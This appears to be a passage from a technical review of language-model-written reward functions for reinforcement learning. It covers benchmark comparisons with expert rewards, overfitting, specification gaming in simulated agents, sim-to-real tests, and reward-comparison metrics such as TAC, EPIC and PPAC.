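Later researchers have repeated the comparison with other search methods and language models. Gao and colleagues tested Eureka, their own RF-Agent, and Revolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks, and let each method generate 80 candidate reward functions per task. Revolve keeps a population of reward functions and combines the better ones. It was designed to use feedback from people, but Gao and colleagues supplied automatic feedback instead. Liu and colleagues later compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on the same seven tasks, with about 80 candidates per method.

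The table's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o rows come from Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the DeepSeek-V4-Flash rows come from Liu and colleagues'. The last column was calculated for this report from the published scores, using Eureka's rule of limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3.

| Language model | Method | Tasks won against the hand-designed reward, of 7 | Published average | Average with limits |
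|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Revolve | 3 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent | 6 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 5 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4o | Revolve | 5 | 2.03 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 7 | 2.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 7 | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RF-Agent | 5 | 2.63 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MLREF | 7 | 3.29 | 1.76 |

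With GPT-4o, most of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka comes from the cabinet task, and limiting scores to between 0 and 3 reduces the lead from 0.68 to about 0.12. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same limits move Eureka into first place. They don't change Revolve's scores with GPT-4o-mini, which were all already in that range. Revolve's published average of 0.67 with that model looks like an error, since its seven published scores average 1.06.

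A count of wins avoids the problem of small denominators but ignores the size of each win. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent would be credited with a win over the expert on the humanoid task, although their scores of 5.91 and 5.89, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.81, are effectively tied.

The language model matters at least as much as the search method. With GPT-4o-mini, Eureka does worse than the experts on four of the seven tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it does better on all seven, although those policies also trained for longer. Liu and colleagues tested MLREF with only the language model changed. When they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, its success rate at opening a bottle cap fell from 98.7% to 4.1%. Over three tasks, the GPT-4o version kept an average of 40.9% of the full system's performance. Performance fell less when they instead removed MLREF's written reflections (53.3%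 kept), its method of weighting components (63.9%) or its store of reusable components (73.2%).

The comparison also depends on how good the expert's hand-designed reward is. Gao and colleagues tested eight reduced versions of RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. When a robot hand had to turn an object, even the worst version scored 14.64, above the hand-designed reward's 11.41. When an ant had to run, neither the reduced versions nor the full RF-Agent reached the hand-designed reward's 6.75.

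The same pattern appears on ten two-handed tasks, where Gao and colleagues allowed 512 candidates per method and used GPT-4o-mini. They grouped the tasks by how well the hand-designed rewards had done. Where those rewards worked well, Eureka and Revolve reached less than half of the experts' success rate on three tasks: opening a bottle cap, stacking blocks, and putting an object in a bucket. RF-Agent matched the experts or did slightly better. Where the hand-designed rewards worked poorly, as with kettles and doors, all the generated rewards did well. The grouping itself produces some of this contrast, since a task is more likely to end up in the "hard" group if its hand-designed reward had unlucky training runs. But we would also expect this contrast if much of the generated rewards' advantage comes from replacing weak baselines.

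Liu and colleagues ran the same ten two-handed tasks but did not include the hand-designed rewards. Average success was 70.8% for MLREF, 66.4% for Eureka and 65.1% for RF-Agent, so the advertised 6.6% improvement is over Eureka. MLREF had the best score on only two of the ten tasks. Eureka's success rate at opening the bottle cap was 99.4%, whereas with GPT-4o-mini it had been less than half the experts' rate.

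### An average that is hard to explain

The largest claimed advantage over experts comes from Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The method, CoUR, asks a language model for a reward made of several terms and then for several versions of each term. It compares the versions both as text and by meaning, and gives each term an uncertainty score:

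U = 1 − max(text similarity, semantic similarity)

A high U means the versions disagree, so the language model rewrites that term. CoUR then tunes the numerical constants in each term separately with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try.

Mo reports averages on the same 29 tasks that Eureka used:

| Reward | Isaac Gym, human-normalised score | Two-handed tasks, success rate |
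|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Hand-designed | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| L2R | 1.69 | 24.4% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
| CoUR | 5.62 | 65.6% |

Text2Reward, a method by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, has a language model write a dense reward as a program, and the model can revise the program in response to human feedback. In Mo's results, Text2Reward does slightly better than Eureka on both benchmarks. Mo does not state how much feedback Text2Reward received, so the small difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

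The success rates are easier to interpret than the normalised scores. Eureka's rewards succeed about 9 percentage points more often than the experts', and CoUR's about 20 points more often. These are large improvements, but a third of CoUR's attempts still fail.

The normalised scores are harder to accept. L2R's score of 1.69 would mean that it comfortably beat the experts on Isaac Gym, although Ma and colleagues found that it fell far behind on the harder tasks. One or two extreme scores could explain the discrepancy, but Mo publishes no results for individual tasks.

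CoUR's scores must be extreme compared with other published figures. An average of 5.62 over nine tasks requires a total of 50.6. The best scores by any method on each of the seven tasks in Liu and colleagues' experiments add up to about 24, including nearly 14 from the cabinet task. With those scores, CoUR would need about 27 more from the remaining two tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball. Both metrics measure how long something stays balanced, so they have a ceiling. Perhaps the hand-designed and sparse rewards scored almost the same on some task in Mo's experiments, which would make the denominator tiny.

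Mo's tests of CoUR's parts don't explain its lead either. Tuning the reward terms separately raised the normalised score by 12.4% over tuning the whole reward at once. Without this gain, CoUR would still average about 5.0, nearly twice Eureka's score. The uncertainty scores mainly reduced computing, cutting the training iterations needed to reach the same performance by 20%. Mo doesn't name the language model or give the total number of candidates, so a stronger model or a larger search could explain much of the difference.

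### Who has the advantage?

Ma and colleagues kept the PPO settings that suit the hand-designed rewards, which gives those rewards an advantage in training. Some generated rewards might have scored higher with settings chosen for them.

The experts also had more than one attempt. A benchmark contains only the final version of each reward, but nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had designed their rewards by trial and error. Nobody recorded how many versions the benchmark designers tried, or whether they improved the reward as far as they could. They may have stopped once a policy learned the task well enough for a benchmark.

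The comparison favors the generated rewards because Eureka uses the task metric to pick one winner from as many as 400 candidates, while the hand-designed reward is a single fixed function. Retraining the winner removes much of the luck in that choice, but it doesn't give the expert as many chances to improve the hand-designed reward.

The expert may also have had goals other than the metric. Someone designing a reward for a running robot might accept a slower pace for a steadier gait, and their reward would then score lower than one designed only for speed. This seriously limits the comparison as a test of whether people would like the behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' user study, most participants preferred a runner that was a little slower than the one trained with the best Eureka reward.

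Unequal training time can also bias the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained their final policies for 20,000 epochs but took the Human and Sparse scores from Gao and colleagues, who used the benchmarks' default training lengths. Eureka's logs for the humanoid task show ten readings at intervals of 100 epochs, which suggests a default of about 1,000. Policies trained on the hand-designed rewards might also have improved with about 20 times as much training, so MLREF's average of 3.29 does not establish how much better its rewards are than the experts'.

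Language models' training data may also include the experts' reward functions, so a model could reproduce them even when they are removed from the prompt. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about these benchmarks, because they were released around or after its September 2021 cutoff. That argument is much weaker for newer models, as the benchmarks' code has been public for years.

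Gao and colleagues addressed this concern by testing RF-Agent, using GPT-4o-mini, on two new tasks for the ant robot. In one, the robot had to lie on its back with its feet in the air, and in the other, it had to run to a checkpoint and return. It succeeded 73% and 82% of the time with RF-Agent's rewards, against 12% and 5% with the sparse rewards. These results are good evidence that the language model can do more than recall a known reward. Gao and colleagues did not compare RF-Agent with an expert, because they considered a hand-designed baseline infeasible for such new tasks. But an expert could presumably have written one, and the comparison would be most informative on new tasks.

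### What a fair contest would look like

A fair comparison would use tasks that neither the experts nor the language model had seen. It would include several experts, because one person's result is weak evidence about experts in general. Like the language model, each expert would receive the task description, the relevant simulator code, the task metric, and the training logs for every version of the reward function they try.

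The experts and the language model would each get the same number of training runs, for example 80. The experts could write fewer versions and use some of their runs to repeat promising ones. The wait for results would be feasible, given that RF-Agent took an average of 9 hours per Isaac Gym task. The researchers should also record how many hours the experts worked and how much the language model cost, because a small loss in performance may be acceptable if it saves a lot of expert time.

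Each side would then submit one reward function. The researchers would tune the training settings for each over the same number of trials, train policies on both for equally long with new random seeds, and publish the raw scores for every task, including ties and losses. They would also need a held-out metric, or ratings from people who did not know which reward had produced which policy.

An easier test would need no new experts. Researchers could use an ordinary optimisation program to try 80 combinations of the hand-designed reward's weights and thresholds, and choose the best by the task metric. None of the comparisons above includes this control. In the kettle task, for example, the program could raise the threshold of 0.7 that kept the spout term inactive. If the tuned reward performed as well as the generated ones, most of their advantage would have come from the search. If it still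 performed much worse, more of the advantage would have come from the language model finding terms or combinations that the expert had left out.

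## Retesting rewards under changed conditions

A task score depends on both the reward function and how it is used in training, so a reward function that has trained one good policy may fail when the algorithm, the settings or the simulator change. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be. They trained policies for a four-legged robot with the same reward function and varied only the simulator's physical conditions, such as friction and gravity. When GPT-4 chose the ranges for these conditions with guidance from earlier simulations, the policies ran the real robot at an average of 1.66 metres per second. Without that guidance, the average was 0.09 metres per second, and 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous.

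### The Hungry-Thirsty experiments

Besides surveying practitioners, Booth and colleagues tested how well a reward function works when settings change. They used Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back to the water.

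A reward function in this world is four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric, in the same order, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values between −1 and 1, removed the combinations that were obviously wrong, and kept 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Then they changed one setting and trained again. Their score adds up the task metric over all of training, so it favours fast learning as well as a good final policy.

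The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] scored about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 new runs at each setting, so luck cannot explain the difference. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, both of which use neural networks. This difference was an extreme case. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap but just over half the original.

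To compare whole rankings, Booth and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau). Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the reward functions rank in the same order under two settings, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. Across the changes in discount factor and learning rate, τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. At 0.12, only 56% of pairs of reward functions are in the same order under both settings. Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts and found τ values between −0.08 and 0.25.

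The true agreement is probably somewhat better than this, because an average of ten runs is noisy, and noise lowers a rank correlation even when the underlying order is the same. The retests also showed that one winner had been lucky. The reward function that had ranked first with a discount factor of 0.8 scored about 88,000 over 1,000 new runs, while the winner for 0.99 scored about 107,000 when tested at 0.8. Still, the best reward for one setting beat the leading rewards from another in 16 of 18 such retests.

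Booth and colleagues call a reward function r₁ overfitted to a training set-up D₁ if some other reward function r₂ exists for which

F(r₁, D₁) > F(r₂, D₁), but F(r₁, D) < F(r₂, D)

F(r, D) is the average task metric of policies trained with reward r across a wider collection of set-ups D. Whether a reward counts as overfitted depends on which set-ups belong in D. A team that will only use PPO has little reason to care how its reward works with A2C, but this matters for a benchmark that other researchers will use to compare algorithms.

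### Thirty experts and the same grid

In the second half of the study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and settings for Hungry-Thirsty. Of the submitted reward functions, 83% led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

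One expert submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. This gives the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which it can collect indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps away and the agent has about a 60% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, so the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. Testing only in the easy layout would not have revealed the fault.

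Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their reward functions. One of them tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that scored 1,031. The test was fairly strict, though, because an expert failed if any reward they had tried beat their final choice by 20,000 points with any one of three algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode.

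All these results concern reward functions that people wrote or that came from a grid of numbers, so the percentages do not apply to rewards written by language models. Those rewards could well overfit for the same reason, because a search like Eureka's also keeps whichever reward works best with one algorithm and one group of settings. Hand-designed rewards can also depend on the training procedure. The one for DrEureka's running task came with a curriculum, a schedule that raises the target speed as training proceeds. Without the curriculum, training with that reward made little progress in simulation, while GPT-4's reward worked with a fixed target.

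### What happens when the agent becomes more capable

A weak agent may never find the loophole in a reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents improve. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on a "true" reward that expressed the intended goal. In their main experiment, they made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. With larger networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly.

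In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The intended goal is a short average journey time, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the stopped cars did not complete their journeys. This behaviour was hard to predict from the small networks' results.

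Longer training can also expose a flawed reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a reward that penalized jerky movement too little. At first, the flawed and true rewards rose together, but with more training the true reward fell. A similar Riverraid reward had caused no problems when only the network size varied, so a test that varies one aspect of capability can miss a flaw.

Pan and colleagues found that most of the flawed rewards had a strong positive correlation with the true ones. They measured the correlation on 30 trajectories at a time, and it was usually lower for fully trained policies than for those from early in training. This makes sense because training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the flawed reward, including the unusual cases where the two rewards disagree. A comparison on ordinary trajectories could easily miss those cases.

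Pan and colleagues put the flaws in the rewards on purpose, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often a language model's rewards would fail. More capability also helped in some cases. When the Riverraid reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger networks survived longer and scored more points. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, though many patients would probably choose the safer treatment.

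### Loopholes in the simulator

DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" for cases where an agent exploits a loophole in the task specification at the expense of the intended outcome. The specification includes the simulated environment as well as the reward. For example, some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. The reward favored surviving without shooting, and the agents did this without ever playing the game. Because the bug was in the environment, nobody could have found it by reading the reward code.

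DrEureka's second task, in which a robot hand turns a cube, involved a simulator fault that the researchers already knew about. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds. Ma and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 for a speed of about 0.25 radians per second and gave no credit in the task metric for anything faster. They write that the policy gets no explicit reward for exceeding this speed, but GPT-4's final reward function does give one. In condensed form, its rotation term is:

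```
spin = w if w <= 0.25 else 0.25 + (1 - exp(0.25 - w))
```

where w is the reported speed. The term is 0.25 at the target speed, 0.88 at 1.25 radians per second, and approaches 1.25 as the speed rises further. A false speed reading could thus earn the agent up to five times as much as the intended behaviour, and the capped metric would not register it. The loophole apparently did little harm in this case. In 20 seconds, the best policy turned a real cube by an average of 9.39 radians, against 3.24 for a policy trained with the human-designed reward and physics settings.

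A more recent paper, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), looks at how language models' rewards go wrong on structured tasks with sparse rewards. It proposes a lightweight diagnostic check that flags such failures while the reward is still under revision. The generated rewards in that work do not generally have the one form of step-by-step guidance that is known to be safe, called potential-based shaping. In this form, the guidance added at each step is

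γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ is any function that scores states. When the agent adds up the discounted guidance over a trajectory, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the values at the start and end. Going round in circles therefore earns nothing extra, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same. An ordinary bonus for being near the goal has no such guarantee. But even potential-based guidance cannot repair a faulty task metric or a bug in the simulator.

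### What a physical robot revealed

DrEureka's running task gives the clearest example of a simulation score that pointed the wrong way. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka's search with two prompts. The first asked only for a robot that runs forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The second added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level and about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg movements, and joints within their limits. The two final reward functions were, in condensed notation:

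```
without_safety = exp(-(v - 2)**2 / 2) - 0.25 * change - 0.25 * rotation

with_safety    = exp(-abs(v - 2)) * exp(-5 * abs(h - 0.34))
                 * exp(-5 * tilt) * within_limits * exp(-0.1 * change)
```

Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, and change is the difference between one action and the next. The variable within_limits is 1 if every joint is inside its range and 0 otherwise.

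The safety instructions changed the structure of the reward as well as its terms. The second function multiplies its terms, so a policy that breaks a joint limit gets no reward for that step, however fast it runs. If the torso is 10 centimetres too low, the reward drops by 39%. The first function penalises abrupt actions and rotation, so someone who checked the code for safety terms would have found two, but it has no terms for height, tilt or joint limits.

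Ma and colleagues trained policies on both rewards without randomising the physics, and measured their speed in metres per second:

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| With safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |

A researcher choosing by simulation score would have picked the reward whose policies could not walk on the real robot. This is strong evidence that the simulation score was a poor guide here, but weaker evidence about safety instructions in general. The experiment compares one final reward function per prompt, and another search might have produced different ones. The second prompt also contains expert knowledge, such as the right torso height, which may explain part of its advantage.

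Randomising the physics during training further improved the robot's performance. The best policies reached 1.83 metres per second on the robot, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed reward and physics settings. They also matched or beat the human-designed version on artificial grass and pavement, and with socks on the robot's feet.

Simulation can also underestimate how well a policy performs. Ma and colleagues trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator modelled as a rigid sphere. The robot stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 seconds on a real ball. The simulated tests were harder because they included a wide range of disturbances.

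### A retest protocol

Together, these experiments suggest a series of checks for any reward function, including one written by a language model:

| Step | What to change or measure | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Train several policies on seeds the search did not use | A lucky training run |
| New layouts | Move the starting point, goals and obstacles | A reward that works only in some versions of the task |
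| Another algorithm or setting | Retrain with a different algorithm, discount factor or learning rate | Overfitting to one training set-up |
| More capability | Train for longer and with a larger network | A loophole that weaker agents do not reach |
| Altered physics | Change friction, mass, motor strength or sensor noise, or use a second simulator | Dependence on a simulator bug or a narrow range of conditions |
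| Side measures | Record energy, contact force and falls | Harmful or wasteful behaviour that the reward ignores |

Researchers should also retest a comparison reward, such as the hand-designed one, in the same way. If both rewards fail with a new algorithm, the algorithm probably needs better settings, but if only the generated reward fails, overfitting is the more likely explanation.

Altered physics allows two tests. The one that takes less compute runs the finished policy in a changed simulator. DrEureka includes a version of this test that changes one physical parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. The running policy tolerated changes in gravity of up to 1 metre per second squared, out of a searched range of 10. It also passed with the friction setting at 0, a result that needs checking because a robot on truly frictionless ground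 could not push itself forward. Changing one parameter at a time also misses harmful combinations, such as low friction with a heavy load.

A policy that fails this test may still have come from a good reward. The second test is to train a new policy on the same reward under the new physics. If that policy succeeds, the reward is sound and the first policy was not trained under varied enough conditions.

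The full protocol requires much less training than the search. If researchers train five policies each for new seeds, another algorithm and altered physics, and five more for five times as long, the total is equivalent to 40 ordinary training runs, or 80 if they also train policies on a comparison reward. Eureka uses 400 runs to find one reward function. Testing new layouts and recording side measures need no extra training.

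Side measures are most informative when they appear in neither the prompt nor the reward. In DrEureka, torso height was no longer an independent check once the prompt had asked for it, but motor torque still was because the final running reward has no torque term. Ma and colleagues measured torque at the robot's hips and found that, with the same reward function, policies trained on very wide ranges of physical conditions used more torque than those trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges.

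Automatic monitoring is less dependable so far. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one of five sets of policies. When researchers compare energy use and falls, they should measure both per metre travelled and at similar speeds, because a robot that stands still uses very little energy and never falls.

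## Measuring agreement with preferences without training a policy

The retests in the previous section take dozens of training runs. Researchers can check a reward function much more quickly, without any training, by running its code on recorded trajectories, ranking them by return, and comparing this ranking with one made by a person who watched the recordings.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain how a faulty reward can look good when researchers judge it only by training an agent on it. In their example, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wanted. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome, under the same reward. Comparing the user's ranking with the reward's would have shown the fault beforehand.

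### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). For every pair of trajectories that the person has compared, the score checks whether the returns fall in the same order:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the formula reduces to Kendall's τ from the previous section, so a TAC of 0.6 means the two agree on 80% of pairs. The person does not have to compare every pair.

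Ties matter most for sparse rewards. Suppose a person ranks four videos and only the best one shows a success. A sparse reward gives that video 1 and the other three 0. The reward ordering matches the person's on three pairs and ties the other three, so TAC is 3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71. No pair is ordered the opposite way, but TAC is below 1 because the reward gives all three failures the same value.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that can complete its trip, stay parked, crash, or drive in a way that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10%. The last option has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

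| Behaviour | Return | Rank by return | Likely rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% success, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The reward function ranks that pair the other way but agrees with them on the other five, so TAC is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

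The fault shows up only because the comparison includes a gamble. A person who watched single recordings of a success, a parked car and a crash would agree with the reward on every pair, and TAC would be 1. Training maximises the average reward over many trips, so a reward can agree with a person about single recordings and still train a car to drive recklessly.

Setting the return for a crash to −100 would lower the gamble's expected return to −1 and raise TAC to 1 on these four behaviours. But even a perfect TAC doesn't measure how the reward function handles risks that nobody compared. For example, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would still have an expected return of 8.9, far above that of a parked car.

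### Why potential-based shaping leaves the ranking alone

Potential-based shaping, the safe form of guidance from the previous section, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, where Φ scores states. Since the best policy stays the same, a fair measure of agreement should give the original and shaped rewards the same score. To see when TAC does, add up the discounted guidance over T steps, where the intermediate terms cancel:

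[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory never ends and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, and the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by the same constant, so their order stays the same.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that, for trajectories that never end, TAC stays the same for every Φ if and only if both sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some choice of Φ will reverse the order of the two sides.

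Real recordings are finite, so the leftover term can matter. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return of a 200-step recording includes about 13% of its final state's potential. Two such recordings might start in the same state, have returns of 3 and 2 before shaping, and end in states with potentials of 0 and 10. Shaping would then add about 1.3 to the second return relative to the first, which is enough to rank it higher. Designers can avoid this by setting the final state's potential to zero if the episode has ended, but not if the recording stops partway through.

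Recordings of different lengths cause a similar problem. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises the return of a long recording more than that of a short one, which can change the ranking. TAC is most reliable when the recordings start in the same state and run for the same time.

### Why raw correlation can mislead

A step-by-step correlation between two rewards lacks this protection. For example, a corridor takes four steps to walk and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the end. Φ is the number of steps completed so far, except at the goal, where it is 0, and γ is 0.99.

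| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 4, reaching the goal | 1 | −2 |

Both columns have a discounted return of 0.97, and both rewards have the same best policy, but their Pearson correlation over these four steps is −1.00 to two decimal places. Eureka's rewards could therefore have the same objective as the hand-designed ones but guide learning differently, even where the correlations between them are weak or negative.

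Measuring the numerical distance between two rewards is no more reliable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. They also note that a tiny reward and its negative are very close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

### EPIC and the need for a reference reward

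Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to remove shaping before comparing two rewards. Its first step converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. The term −R(s, A, S′) subtracts the average reward for leaving state s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers this average by Φ(s) too, so the subtraction cancels the change. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) does the same for the next state, and the last term removes the constant that is left over.

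The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical objectives have an EPIC distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the correlation already ignores scale and constant shifts, so the standard form only has to remove the effect of shaping. The two corridor rewards have an EPIC distance of 0 despite their correlation of −1.00.

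Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for the other reward, the return it loses under the reference reward R is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the reference reward. K is at least 1, and it grows if the chosen transitions under-represent those that the best policies make. The guarantee is loose. With K = 10, the distance has to fall below about 0.006, which means a correlation above 0.9999, before the possible loss is smaller than the return from earning a reward of size ‖R‖ at every step.

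Later researchers have criticised both steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the standard form requires a learned reward's values for transitions far from its training data, where they are inaccurate. A reward written as code will return a number for any two states, but a term that measures movement since the last step gives an absurd value if the robot seems to jump across the room. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, since some may become possible when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no worst-case guarantee for comparisons between arbitrary pairs of policies instead of only the best ones. Their own family of distances, STARC, has such a guarantee but depends on the environment's dynamics.

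All these distances need a reference reward, which is the larger obstacle for generated rewards. With a hand-designed reward as the reference, EPIC could test the claim that Eureka's rewards are new, because any difference it found could not come from shaping. It would still measure distance from one expert's code, which may be a poor description of what people want. Where no reference exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in reward on a large amount of human data. If the stand-in lies within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate lies within 0.10 of the stand-in, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But nobody can measure the stand-in's distance from the true reward when the true reward exists only in people's heads.

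Researchers can also compute TAC against a reference reward instead of a person's preferences. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for R4, a method for learning reward functions, and for four other methods. R4's learned reward had the highest TAC for a walking robot (0.72) and a standing humanoid (0.63), but for a running cheetah it scored 0.60, while another method scored 0.88. These scores measure how well each method recovered the benchmark's own reward. The trajectories came from training, so the scores are not strictly comparable if each method was scored on its own trajectories.

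### Generating a ranking from a few preferences

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a score that they say needs neither reinforcement learning nor a reference reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories, one chosen and one rejected, and builds a longer ranking in between:

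1. An imitation-learning algorithm estimates, from the chosen trajectories, how good each action is if an expert takes over afterwards.
2. A second model learns to copy the rejected trajectories. This is the lowest policy in the ranking.
3. The method repeatedly shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates, and keeps several versions along the way. In theory, each is better than the one before.
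4. It runs these policies in the simulator, computes their average returns under the candidate reward, and measures the rank correlation between the returns and the known order.

Steps 1 to 3 do involve training, but only once per set of preferences, however many reward functions the researchers want to compare.

The theory assumes that all the chosen trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a single worse policy. Human preference data rarely meet these assumptions. Both walks in a comparison may be clumsy, so the chosen one need not come from an expert, and the same trajectory may be chosen in one comparison and rejected in another.

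The experiments avoided this difficulty by using no people. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and treated its recordings as the chosen ones, with the rejected ones coming from an earlier checkpoint of the same agent. They then scored five rewards of known quality on a grid-world puzzle with a key and a door, and on a running cheetah robot:

| Candidate reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid world | PPAC, cheetah |
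|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the good rewards from the flawed ones, and TAC does not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to TAC's reliance on pairs, but the choice of recordings probably matters as much. Every pair compares a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and no recording shows an agent pursuing the unrelated goal, though a person could have added one. The constant reward's score of −1 in the grid world probably comes from the problem with lengths described above, since a slower agent collects the constant for more steps.

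STARC did poorly in the same tests. It should give the shaped reward a distance of 0 from the true reward, but on the cheetah task it gave that reward a larger distance than the reward with the small bonus, apparently because the mathematical guarantee does not hold under every approximation.

Computing PPAC does not require a reference reward, but the evidence for it so far comes from one. Human intent could enter only through the labels on the original pairs, and the algorithm generates everything in between.

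### Do people choose better rewards with TAC?

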